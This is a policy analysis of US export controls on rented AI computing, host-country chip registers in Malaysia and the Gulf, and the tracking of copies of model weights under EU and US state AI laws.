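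**The 90-day deadline.** Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to restricted customers before publication must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale observes that BIS did not identify which prohibition these licences would lift, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) adds that it is unclear what happens to a data centre that has applied but is still waiting for a decision on that date. The practical threat is the loss of future chips, so an operator that depends on Nvidia for its next expansion has a strong reason to apply. BIS will then learn from the application about an arrangement that may never have appeared in an export record. An operator that drops its Chinese customers before the deadline need not apply under this provision, so BIS may learn nothing about what those customers had rented.

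No licence is needed for computing power used only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in an app. The system must only rank, filter or suggest, so any tool that generates text, images or code does not qualify. To use the exception, the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it made. This could help ByteDance and Alibaba, but only with chips that they keep separate from their chatbots. Katten found that the rule contradicts its preamble, the explanatory text before it. The rule exempts operators serving recommender systems, but the preamble says they may continue for 90 days and then need a licence.

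### Three customers of one operator

Suppose a company in Thailand runs two linked data centres filled with H100s and has three customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Customer A, a Singapore company, and customer B, an Irish one, have the same ultimate parent in Beijing. Customer C is an unrelated firm in Shanghai.

| Customers | H100s | Aggregate TPP at 15,800 per chip | Above 12 million? |
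|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 500 | 7.90 million | No |
| B alone | 400 | 6.32 million | No |
| C alone | 400 | 6.32 million | No |
| A and B, by common parent | 900 | 14.22 million | Yes |
| A, B and C together | 1,300 | 20.54 million | Yes |

An operator that checked each contract separately would find no customer over the threshold. Katten advises operators to add up computing power by customer group, which puts A and B over the threshold and leaves C under it. WilmerHale understands BIS to add up the access of all the restricted companies at the linked sites, so C's chips count too.

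Both readings lead to a licence here, but they would give different results if A left. B and C would then have 6.32 million each, which is below the threshold, but 12.64 million together, which is above it. The rule's published summaries don't settle which reading is correct, and Morrison Foerster lists the method of aggregation among the main points companies should comment on. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator would use the combined total.

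The result also affects the operator's other business. The licence requirement covers chips going to a data centre that serves restricted customers above the threshold. On that wording, a supplier would need a licence even for chips intended for a Thai bank's use, if they were going to the same linked sites. Operators therefore have a reason to keep Chinese customers in a separate facility, or to turn them away once they approach 12 million.

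### Licences for five countries and monthly reports

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of how the chips are used. When reviewing applications, BIS will consider the effect on US security, how well the country's own export controls work and how closely the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. The Commerce Department can add countries to the five. When a recipient is exempt because it has a US head office or parent, the supplier's monthly report under section 743.10 is due by the first business day of the following month. The National Law Review (2026) lists the report's contents.

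| Field in the monthly report | Use in counting chips |
|---|---|
| Parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents | Assigns the delivery to a corporate group |
| Ultimate destination and any additional end users | Assigns it to a country and names users known to the supplier |
| Export classification, down to the paragraph | Separates categories of controlled chips and servers |
| Product name and stock number | Identifies the exact model |
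| TPP | Gives the speed of the item |
| Quantity | Gives the size of the delivery and, multiplied by TPP, its aggregate TPP |
| Date of the transaction | Shows when capacity grew |

If an American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary received 1,000 H100s in March 2027, the supplier would have to report them by 1 April. BIS could then add 15.8 million TPP to its figures for that company in Malaysia. After a year of such reports, it could know fairly well how many chips American groups had received in each of the five countries. It would know much less about how many were still running, because the reports record only transactions. The report also has no field for how much capacity the recipient rents out, or to whom, beyond the end users known at the time.

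The monthly reports therefore cover the owners BIS has the least doubt about. For a Malaysian or Singaporean recipient, BIS instead receives a licence application before the shipment. BIS generally receives neither document for deliveries to Norway or Japan, unless the data-centre control or another restriction applies. Suppliers keep the records of their customer checks, and BIS sees them only if it asks.

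In addition to the exemption for preapproved companies, BIS presumes that it will approve licence applications for the United Arab Emirates, according to Legal 500. Holland & Knight describes the licence requirement as new, whereas Legal 500 says BIS preserved the favourable treatment it had granted in July 2026. In either case, an approved Emirati company would still be subject to the data-centre control if it rented more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

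### The claim that some renting was already illegal

In the preamble, BIS asserts that some of these arrangements have needed a licence since 2023. It argues that chips are "for" a Chinese company if that company bought them, directly or indirectly, or was the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre's capacity, where primary means more than 50% of total compute. BIS says the control "has never been limited" to chips sent to such companies as recipients, and that companies should voluntarily disclose any violations.

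Morrison Foerster calls assertions of this kind contestable, and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks the idea that a prohibition had been in force for three years without companies noticing. BIS's reading of "for an entity" isn't absurd, since an operator that builds a data centre for a single Chinese tenant could be said to buy the chips for that tenant. But BIS's earlier advice on computing capacity had suggested the opposite, so a company accused over a 2024 lease would have a good argument that it lacked fair notice.

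The 50% test and the new threshold also cover different data centres. A Chinese company that uses 120 of the 200 H100s in a small facility is the primary user, although its 1.9 million TPP is far below the 12 million threshold. A company that rents 800 H100s in a facility with 10,000 exceeds the threshold but uses only 8% of the capacity, so an operator has to check both. BIS could learn about past rentals from voluntary disclosures, but a company that files one reports itself for conduct it may have thought was legal, and Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer first.

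### The dispute over controlling cloud computing

The case for the rule starts with the fact that a developer can train the same model on rented chips as on its own. If the United States has good reason to keep a Chinese company from buying 10,000 Blackwell chips, it has much the same reason to keep the company from renting them in Malaysia for a year. BIS describes the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on shipments. Renting does allow more control than selling, since an operator can cut off a tenant but a seller can't recall chips from a buyer in Shanghai. That control is of little use, though, if nobody knows who the tenant is, and the operator can't take back a model that the tenant has already trained and copied.

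The most serious doubt is whether BIS has the legal power to do this. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and WilmerHale questions whether that law lets BIS regulate a service that one foreign company provides to another. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the 2018 law to remote access through cloud computing. An opponent in court could ask why BIS wanted a new law if it already had the power. The House of Representatives has passed the bill with support from both parties, but it had not become law by 18 November 2026. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

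BIS drafted the rule so that the licence attaches to the hardware and its use. According to The Vanguard USA, which cites TechCrunch, the text describes the control as "a logical extension of existing controls". This approach works well for new shipments, where BIS is deciding whether chips may go to a particular data centre. It is harder to defend when the chips have been in Thailand for two years and only the customer is new, because BIS must then treat a change of use as a transfer. A law that expressly covered remote access would remove much of this doubt.

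The rule also restricts what foreign companies can do in their own countries. A Thai company may need US permission to rent out machines it owns in Thailand, even if the customer's business is legal under Thai law. BIS adds that it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Supporters can reply that US law has long applied to controlled American technology after export, and that buyers know this when they order it. That reply is stronger for chips bought after 19 November, whose buyers get written notice of the condition, than for chips already installed.

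Operators face costs even if they have no Chinese customers, because their suppliers will ask them to prove it. Katten recommends contract terms that ban restricted use and resale and allow audits, and tells lenders to add export checks before they finance a data centre. Rentals below the threshold don't need a licence, but an operator still has to identify its customers before it can add up their chips. Most of these records are ones that Heim and colleagues proposed cloud providers should keep for safety purposes. A large operator would probably need many of them for billing, but a small company that sells through resellers would have to set up more new record-keeping.

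Nvidia's objection is commercial. Before the rule appeared, the company blamed export controls for the loss of the Chinese market to foreign competitors and warned that "America cannot afford to lose all of Asia next", The Next Web reported. Nvidia has an obvious interest, but it would lose some business, because Chinese demand is a major reason for Southeast Asia's data-centre boom. How much depends on whether other customers take the capacity and how many licences BIS grants. President Trump has also cleared exports of the H200 to China, yet the same chip counts towards the threshold when a Chinese company rents it in Malaysia.

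Operators who lose access to Nvidia chips might turn to Chinese ones, such as Huawei's Ascend. To discourage this, BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" US export rules, according to Mondaq. If operators bought them anyway, the United States would lose oversight as well as sales, because its monthly reports and customer checks depend on suppliers who need its permission to ship. A Malaysian data centre that ran entirely on Huawei chips would have no such supplier.

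## What host governments know and what partners agree to disclose

A data centre needs a site, a grid connection and customs clearance for its equipment, even if it runs entirely on Huawei chips. The host state handles all three, so it could learn things about the machines in its territory that no foreign agency can. Malaysia has only begun to collect this information. In the Gulf, the United States has relied more on negotiated agreements, in which a partner gets chips in return for promises about who will use them.

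### What Malaysia has on record

| Record a host state could keep | Use in counting chips | Malaysia in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | Shows who brought chips in, and how many | No permit needed; the trade minister says officials do not know the importers |
| Re-exports | Shows which chips left again | Permit needed since July 2025 for high-performance AI chips of US origin |
| Power connections | Limits how large a site can be | Disclosure planned |
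| Operators and locations | Tells inspectors where to go and whom to ask | 117 approved projects, 55 of them operating; fuller disclosure planned |
| Tenants and their customers | Links chips to users | Trade ministry has no details from operators about customers based in China |

Malaysia introduced the export permits under American pressure. Malaysian officials said in May 2025 that the Trump administration was pushing the country to strengthen its controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI Chip Curbs* (2025). The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the requirements that followed in July cover export, transit and transshipment. They do not cover imports.

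Export permits are hard to enforce if inspectors don't know how many chips were imported. Suppose 10,000 chips arrive at a data centre and the owner gets permits to send 2,000 abroad. An inspector who knew both figures would expect 8,000 on site, and would ask about the missing 1,000 if only 7,000 were there. Without the import figure, the inspector couldn't tell that any were missing.

On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), which cites the national news agency, Bernama. Six days later he said he had not yet seen documents showing that tenants had traded chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged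 re-exports*. The two statements are consistent if he based the first on what others had told him. Investigators planned to check shipping manifests and customs declarations, but a company that smuggled chips out probably would not have listed them accurately.

"We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on 1 December. He has asked Washington for a list of the companies. Malaysian officials want it for a public registry and to monitor whether equipment later leaves the country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Most shipments needed no licence before BIS's November rule, so BIS may not have a full list of earlier buyers. Sales records from Nvidia and the companies that build servers with its chips are probably a better source for those buyers.

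Malaysia could also do more without American help. Its customs department receives declarations that name the importer, but tariffs group goods by broad type, so an AI server can enter under the same heading as an ordinary one. If Malaysia made importers state the chip model, officials could find shipments of AI servers.

### The planned disclosure law

The law that Johari announced on 12 November would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes for AI) they import. He also wants to know where each data centre is and which operators and large cloud companies are behind it. The Digital Ministry is drafting a data-centre bill, which it expects to bring to Parliament in 2027. Operators will have to pay for electricity capacity they reserve but do not use, which should bring their reservations closer to what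 they need.

The disclosure duty will apply only to GPUs subject to US export controls. The register would help with compliance under US rules, but it would not measure all the computing power in the country. If a data centre replaced its Nvidia chips with Chinese ones outside those controls, its declared total would fall even if its computing power grew. It is uncertain whether the duty would cover Huawei's Ascend chips, because BIS has warned that using them may breach US rules.

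Johari described a duty on data centres to report the chips they import. In colocation, the tenant may import the chips, so the law won't cover them unless it also applies to tenants. The law would also need a separate provision for chips already installed in the 55 operating centres. According to The Vanguard USA, Tom's Hardware noted that the minister did not say whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites. The chip model matters because a B200 has more than twice the total processing performance of an H100. Serial numbers would stop a company from showing inspectors the same chips at two sites.

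Malaysia's trade ministry also intends to collect information about data centre customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that the ministry's current lack of customer data was understandable because Malaysia had not previously required operators to disclose their customers, and most operators have confidentiality agreements with them. The Straits Times carried The Star's report as *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

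Even without those agreements, a colocation operator often could not name the final users. It normally has no account on the tenant's machines and cannot read encrypted traffic. The tenant can take on a new customer, or move an existing one to different machines, without anyone entering the building. A disclosure law would therefore have to require tenants to identify the users, and a tenant that sells through resellers would have to ask them. Tan recommends a secure and confidential reporting channel, so that authorities can identify the affected sites without exposing commercial information. Operators would probably accept that more readily than a public registry of their customers.

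### The AI Diffusion Rule's tiers and approved operators

The United States once planned a worldwide system that would have routinely provided some of this information. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided countries into three tiers. The first tier was 18 countries, mostly close allies, which could buy unlimited chips. The third tier was China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries, whose applications BIS would normally refuse. All other countries, from India and Israel to Yemen, were in the second tier, and each could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027.

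CSIS converts that allowance to about 22,000 B200s. The 36,000 Blackwell chips planned for ByteDance in Malaysia would have exceeded the whole country's share.

Companies could build beyond the national limit if BIS approved them as "validated end users". A universal approval let companies from first-tier countries build in second-tier countries. American companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power at home and no more than 7% in any one second-tier country. A national approval would have let a second-tier company install the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. BIS strongly encouraged such companies to get an assurance from their own government first, and four US departments would then review the application.

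Universal operators had to meet 19 requirements, including reporting chip installations, checking customers and notifying the authorities when training an advanced model (the rule's threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP). To apply the national limits, BIS would also have needed a running total for each country. That total would have left out purchases of up to about 1,700 H100s, which required only a notification and did not count towards the limits.

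When BIS repealed the unenforced rule in November 2026, it also ended the approved-operator programme for data centres, as Katten notes. The programme began in 2024, before the tiers. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, found no sign that any Gulf company had joined, and suggested that the programme's requirements may have been too strict or that governments preferred tailor-made deals for strategic projects.

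### What the United Arab Emirates has agreed to

When Microsoft invested in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, the two signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it binds the companies, although both governments had a say in the negotiations. The text is unpublished, but according to the company statements and press reports Chavez relied on, G42 must check who its customers are and exclude Chinese entities. A joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter, and the agreement provides for financial penalties and for arbitration in London.

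G42 therefore answers first to Microsoft, which has a seat on its board and a commercial interest in its success. Microsoft runs the cloud software in the facilities the agreement covers, so it can check at least some of what G42 tells the committee. But the agreement appears to leave out G42's projects that use other companies' technology, and some that use Microsoft's technology without Microsoft operating it.

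It is also unclear whether the agreement required G42 to break with China. The Decoder described the sale of G42's Chinese shareholdings as an American condition. Chavez describes the sale, and the removal of Huawei equipment, as voluntary steps beyond the agreement, taken under geopolitical pressure. If Chavez is right, G42 could buy such stakes again without necessarily breaching the agreement.

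The next and much larger project was Stargate UAE, a computing campus that G42 is building with OpenAI, Nvidia and other companies. A preliminary 2025 agreement between the US and UAE governments reportedly allowed the UAE up to 500,000 Blackwell chips a year, with 400,000 going to American companies there and 100,000 to G42. Chavez expected the export licences to require logs, audits and US inspection rights. As of October 2025, though, Stargate had no assurance agreement like Microsoft's, and the governments had not settled the detailed security conditions.

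In July 2026 BIS dropped the licence requirement for advanced chips going to Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Every end user in the transaction must be on the approved list. The list is public, but it doesn't state or limit the number of chips.

BIS expected the rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year across all the goods it covers. Exporters still have to keep records, and BIS has an export control officer in the UAE. But the rule does not require G42 to report regularly how many chips it runs or who uses them. The monthly reports introduced in November do not cover the UAE, so BIS may receive more regular figures on an American company's chips in Malaysia than on its chips in Abu Dhabi.

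There is little public information about whether the Emirati side has kept its promises, and the July approval is better evidence of political trust than of compliance. In the notice, BIS calls the UAE a regional leader in trade controls and cites its help during the American war against Iran, but publishes no audit results. Chavez wrote in 2025 that there were still reports of possible diversion to Chinese companies.

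BIS's approvals for G42 and Core42 also expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and if the two have not become US companies by then, they must apply again. Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a condition. They did not know whether G42 could satisfy it by incorporating in an American state or would have to sell a majority stake. G42 said it already had substantial ties to the United States and would comply with all applicable requirements.

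### Saudi Arabia's arrangements

Saudi Arabia's two largest projects both involve Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. In October 2025 Chavez found no published security agreement for either project and no US-Saudi framework like the one the US has with the UAE. In the first project, Amazon's cloud division would operate the cloud software, so an American company could see some of how customers use the machines. In the second, Humain would own and run the machines, starting with 18,000 Nvidia chips. Chavez considers the second riskier because problems are harder to identify from further away.

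He expected licences for Saudi Arabia to include the same audit and inspection terms as those for the UAE, but no one had disclosed a licence for the first 18,000 chips. Further exports would need individual licences, and the July 2026 rule changed this only for the UAE. BIS may therefore receive more paperwork about Humain than about G42, although Humain has promised less in public.

By October 2026 Humain had expanded its Nvidia deal with a plan for 84 megawatts of computing capacity. It set aside 50 megawatts, about 60% of the new capacity, for an American customer that The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name. A licence application would presumably identify the customer to BIS, but outsiders cannot tell who it is.

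### National registers and negotiated assurances compared

A national register can cover every data centre in a country, including those whose owners have made no promises to the US government. A partner's assurance covers only that partner, and sometimes only part of its business, but it can provide more detail. For example, Malaysia's ministry would receive a chip count, whereas Microsoft can observe activity in the cloud it operates for G42.

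Assurances can also become outdated as a site grows. Chavez gives the example of a Gulf operator with 100,000 licensed chips that adds a few thousand more, then extra power and cooling, then another building. Each addition may comply with the rules, but after several, US officials have not assessed the site as it now stands. A regularly updated register would record this growth, but someone would still have to compare the new figures with what officials had approved.

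Neither approach gives outsiders much access. Johari said that if the US authorities needed confirmation, they could "always check with the government", but Malaysia can confirm only what its own files contain. Inspection rights in a Gulf licence would let American officials check for themselves, but would not help a third country, such as China, find out how much computing power the United States and its partners held in the Gulf.

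Confidentiality is easier to manage in a register, because a government can publish totals and withhold customers' names. In a private agreement like the one between Microsoft and G42, both companies have reasons to keep problems quiet, since Microsoft has invested in G42 and G42 needs American chips. Arbitration in London is normally confidential, so even a formal dispute over a breach might not become public.

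A register rests on law and doesn't need each company's consent, which is an advantage if a partner's interests change. The host government might still enforce it lightly. Data centres made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved between January and September 2026, The Straits Times reports, so strict enforcement could be expensive.

Under an assurance, Washington can withhold the next shipment, which works best while the partner still wants more chips. The April 2027 deadline sets a date for doing so. But the UAE also has influence over Washington. EnterpriseAM cites its investments in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, its pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and the American military bases on its soil. If the relationship broke down, the chips already delivered would remain in Emirati data centres. Chavez warns that a host's sovereignty over physical assets may then override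 American influence, and Washington could lose its inspections and reports when it most wanted them.

### Sovereignty and unequal burdens

Malaysia argues that the country that makes the chips should do more of the checking. Johari notes that Malaysia does not make them and says the United States should vet buyers and tell Malaysia which companies plan to bring chips in, so that Malaysian authorities can monitor their use. On 18 November he said Washington had sent nothing official about its new rule and that he knew only what the media had reported. He still told operators to comply with the rule or leave the country.

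His argument is reasonable for sales, because the seller and its government are best placed to refuse a buyer. It is weaker for imports, because Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021 according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, doesn't need American permission to ask importers what they are bringing in.

The complaint about unequal treatment is harder to answer. In Malaysia, a locally owned company now needs a licence for advanced chips, while an American-owned one does not. Washington can reply that American groups are within reach of its courts, but a Malaysian company would still need the licence even if it offered the monthly reports that Washington accepts for American groups.

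CSIS made a similar point about the tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule. Poland and the Baltic states were in the second tier despite their strong support for American security policy. Defenders of the rule said it would affect few countries, because more than three-quarters of AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and the rest of the first tier. CSIS answered that this understated the harm to countries like Malaysia, where analysts expected capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027. It warned that second-tier countries might together develop their own AI systems that relied less on American technology, which would leave them with less to report to Washington.

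Closer American oversight could damage G42's business. The company sells "sovereign AI", which lets governments in the Middle East and Africa use its computing power while keeping legal and political control as if they owned the whole system. If G42 became American, its data would be subject to US warrants. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise the core pitch".

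European governments have raised the same issue with American cloud companies. Chavez cites Bleu, a French cloud venture with Microsoft, and a partnership between Germany's T-Systems and Google Cloud as responses to demands for local jurisdiction and rules on data access. If such ventures keep their customer records under local law, a foreign government may have to ask the host state for them.

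## Keeping track of AI models held by partners and allied militaries

A host government could know every chip and tenant in its data centres and still not know which AI models the tenants had, because a model can cross a border without a shipment, a customs declaration or a new power connection. Developers usually know whom they first supplied, but the main AI laws do not require them to provide a list of copies, and several do not cover military use.

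### Why copies are hard to count

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them with one command, whereas making another chip takes a factory. The copy will work exactly like the original. An inspector who watches a partner erase a model from a server knows only that this server no longer holds it. There may still be a backup in the next building, or a copy that an engineer sent abroad a month earlier.

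Inspectors can identify a copy of a model more easily than they can count the copies. They can compute a short digital fingerprint of the model's files, called a hash, and compare it with the hash of the version the developer declared. Identical copies have the same hash, so a match does not show how many copies exist. The hash also changes if someone retrains the model slightly or stores its numbers less precisely to save space, even though the model can still do almost everything it did before.

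The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in its January 2025 framework that stolen weights could be "copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". This is only a slight exaggeration. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up about 1.05 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A connection carrying 10 gigabits per second would transfer it in about 14 minutes.

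Running the model takes much more equipment. To work at a useful speed, the chips need to hold all the weights in their own memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. The model just fits on one server, with 78 gigabytes left for the text it is processing. If each parameter took two bytes, the model would need at least 15 chips, which in practice means two such servers. At half a byte per parameter, it would fit on four chips.

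Inspectors can therefore check hardware in a way that they can't check copies of a model. An inspector who finds 1,000 H200s in a data centre knows that they can run at most 125 copies of this model at once in its one-byte form. She doesn't know whether they are running it at all, and the limit doesn't apply to copies in storage. But a stored copy can't do anything until someone loads it onto chips, which take up space and draw power.

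Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so a limit designed for training may still allow heavy use. An H200 has the same total processing performance as an H100, so about 758 H200s reach the November 2026 threshold for rented computing. A cluster that size would need more than four years at full speed to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount of training at which American state laws start to apply, but it could immediately run 94 copies of the finished model, each serving many users.

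### Service access, hosted copies and open weights

What a developer can still see, and what it can take back, depends on how the partner got the model.

| How the partner uses the model | Who holds the weights | What the developer can see | What the developer can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's service | The developer, or a cloud company working for it | Accounts and amount of use; the content of requests if the contract allows | All further use |
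| From a copy on the partner's machines | The partner | Whatever the partner or the software reports back | Updates, support and the legal right to use the model |
| From openly released weights | Anyone who has downloaded them | Downloads from its own site, at most | Only versions it has not yet released |

With service access, the partner sends requests over a network and gets answers. If the developer closes the account, the partner keeps only the answers it has already received. The weights may still be abroad because, as BIS noted, American developers may need to store models in other countries to serve customers there well. When a cloud company resells the service, the developer may see less, since the reseller has the customer's account.

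A copy of the model on the partner's own machines suits an army or ministry that won't send its questions to a foreign company. The developer then depends on what the partner agreed to report. On a network cut off from the internet, the software can't send anything back to the developer. If the relationship ends, the developer can stop sending updates and demand that the partner delete the copy, but it can't reliably confirm the deletion. It can make withdrawal more practical by encrypting the weights so that they run only on approved chips with a key it renews periodically. This works as long as the partner, which has physical possession of the machines, can't bypass these controls.

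Once a developer releases weights openly, it can't recall them. Meta announced in September 2025 that it was making its Llama models available to NATO and several allied governments. Anyone could already download the files, so the announcement mainly concerned what Meta's terms allowed. An army that downloaded Llama, whether before or after the announcement, would not appear in any record of deliveries.

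### What a foreign affiliate's model triggers under AI law

In the European Union, reporting depends on whether a company puts a model on the EU market. The AI Act applies to the provider of a general-purpose model wherever that provider is based. It presumes that a model has the capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Before placing a model on the market, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there, who keeps the technical documents and deals with the Commission's AI Office. (Providers of open models are exempt from appointing one unless the model poses a systemic risk.)

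The documents must give the number of parameters, the computing power used in training and the methods of distribution. The AI Office could learn from them that a developer supplies copies for customers to run themselves, but not who those customers are or where the copies are. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a partner that retrains a model normally becomes a provider in its own right only if the retraining takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

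The American state laws start at ten times the European threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Frontier developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million are classed as large and have heavier duties. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or has the same controlling owner, so the definition would cover a foreign subsidiary even if it were owned through several holding companies.

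But the law uses affiliates only to measure the developer's size. It doesn't require the developer to list them or report which of them hold its models. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines affiliates the same way and uses them for the same purpose. The legislature amended the act in early 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

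Suppose that a Californian developer above the revenue threshold has a subsidiary in Singapore.

| What the subsidiary does | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a new model | The provider notifies the Commission if the model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP and is for the EU market | Above 10²⁶ operations, the subsidiary may itself be a frontier developer |
| Stores a copy of its parent's model | No separate report | No separate report; the parent's risk summaries may mention it |
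| Offers the model to customers | Duties apply if the offer places the model on the EU market | A public report for a new or substantially modified model, but none for each customer |

An American state would struggle to make a foreign subsidiary comply with its law. New York's RAISE Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a model that a subsidiary trained in Singapore and offered only in Asia would fall outside it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists this restriction among the differences from California's law.

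The middle row of the table also needs qualifying, because both states define deploying a model as making it available to a "third party" and neither defines that term. If a wholly owned subsidiary is not a third party, giving it a copy is presumably internal use, which the parent must cover in the summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments that it sends to the state, normally every three months. If the subsidiary is a third party, the parent must publish a transparency report, but only when the model is new or substantially modified. The report covers the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, plus summaries of risk assessments if the developer is large, but not who received the weights. Sending a model to a partner mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment.

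These laws also do not guarantee that the authorities will hear of a stolen copy. A large developer must publish how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, but theft of the weights is reportable only when it "results in death or bodily injury" or leads to one of the other harms the law covers. If thieves copied a model from a partner's server in Singapore and none of these harms had yet followed, the developer could know of the theft but have no duty under either act to report it as a critical safety incident. Developers must report incidents that do qualify within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if lives are at immediate risk.

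New York will also require large developers to file a statement of ownership every two years. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and anyone who did in the previous five years. If the ultimate parent is a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The statement therefore identifies the developer's owners but not its subsidiaries. It also lists the developer's offices in New York State. The developer must renew the statement early if ownership of the model changes, but licensing a copy to a partner would probably not count as such a change.

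Illinois modelled its law, SB 315, largely on the other two. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and unlike the others, it requires annual audits by independent third parties (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Large developers will send the state's emergency-management agency summaries of the risks from internal use, and will report serious incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and an audit begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

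The audits could be more useful for tracking copies than any of the written reports. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists cybersecurity and internal governance among the subjects of the framework. An auditor who checked how a developer protects its weights would have reason to ask where it keeps them, including on partners' machines. Whether auditors ask will depend on how they and the state interpret their task.

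The public will see little of this, because California and New York exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymised totals of incidents each year. California's law does give some protection to employees responsible for assessing the risk of such incidents if they warn the attorney general or a federal authority of a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A careless transfer of weights could create such a danger.

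### Federal reporting and the export control on weights

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the US government who owned and possessed the weights and how the weights were protected. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule requiring American companies, including their foreign branches, to report this information every quarter. A subsidiary, unlike a branch, is a separate legal entity, so one incorporated in Singapore would not have had to file, though its American parent might have had to name it as a holder of the weights. BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the quarterly reports never began.

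A week before the revocation, BIS had issued an export control on model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The new category, 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Sending such weights from the United States to any other country would have required a licence or an exception. The control also covered weights produced abroad on chips subject to US export rules, so a company could not have avoided it by training on those chips in a foreign data centre. Fine-tuned or compressed versions of foreign-made models would have remained under the control, so a small change that altered a model's hash would not have exempted it.

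The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left two large groups of models out of the control. It exempted published weights because it judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks at the time. A developer could retrain a published model without bringing it under the control, as long as the retraining used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was greater. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal them when a better model was free. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved. BIS placed no new restrictions on using a model through the developer's service.

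Partner companies headquartered in the United States or the rule's 18 first-tier countries could have received model weights without a licence, at home or in any unrestricted country. BIS would normally have refused licences for everyone else, including G42, Humain and the armed forces of 19 of NATO's 32 members, among them Poland, Portugal and Greece.

The exception for close allies would not have let BIS count the copies of model weights sent abroad under it. An exporter using the exception for chips had to obtain a certificate from the buyer and send it to BIS. For weights, the preamble to the rule required only that the exporter tell the recipient how BIS classified them. BIS could have had records of every refused application from Riyadh but none of the copies sent to London, even though it acknowledged that weights could be stolen or diverted even from a trustworthy recipient in an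 allied country.

It also warned American cloud companies that the US subsidiary of a foreign company from outside the first tier might train a model on their machines and then send the finished weights to its parent. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights and, if that required a licence, either apply for one or tell the customer to do so.

BIS repealed the unenforced rule in November 2026, including the exception for allies, the provision covering weights made abroad, and 4E091, the National Law Review reports. The new rule on rented computing covers models through the chips used to train or supply them. BIS also warned in May 2025 that it might blacklist a foreign company for training a model for a Chinese company if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq.

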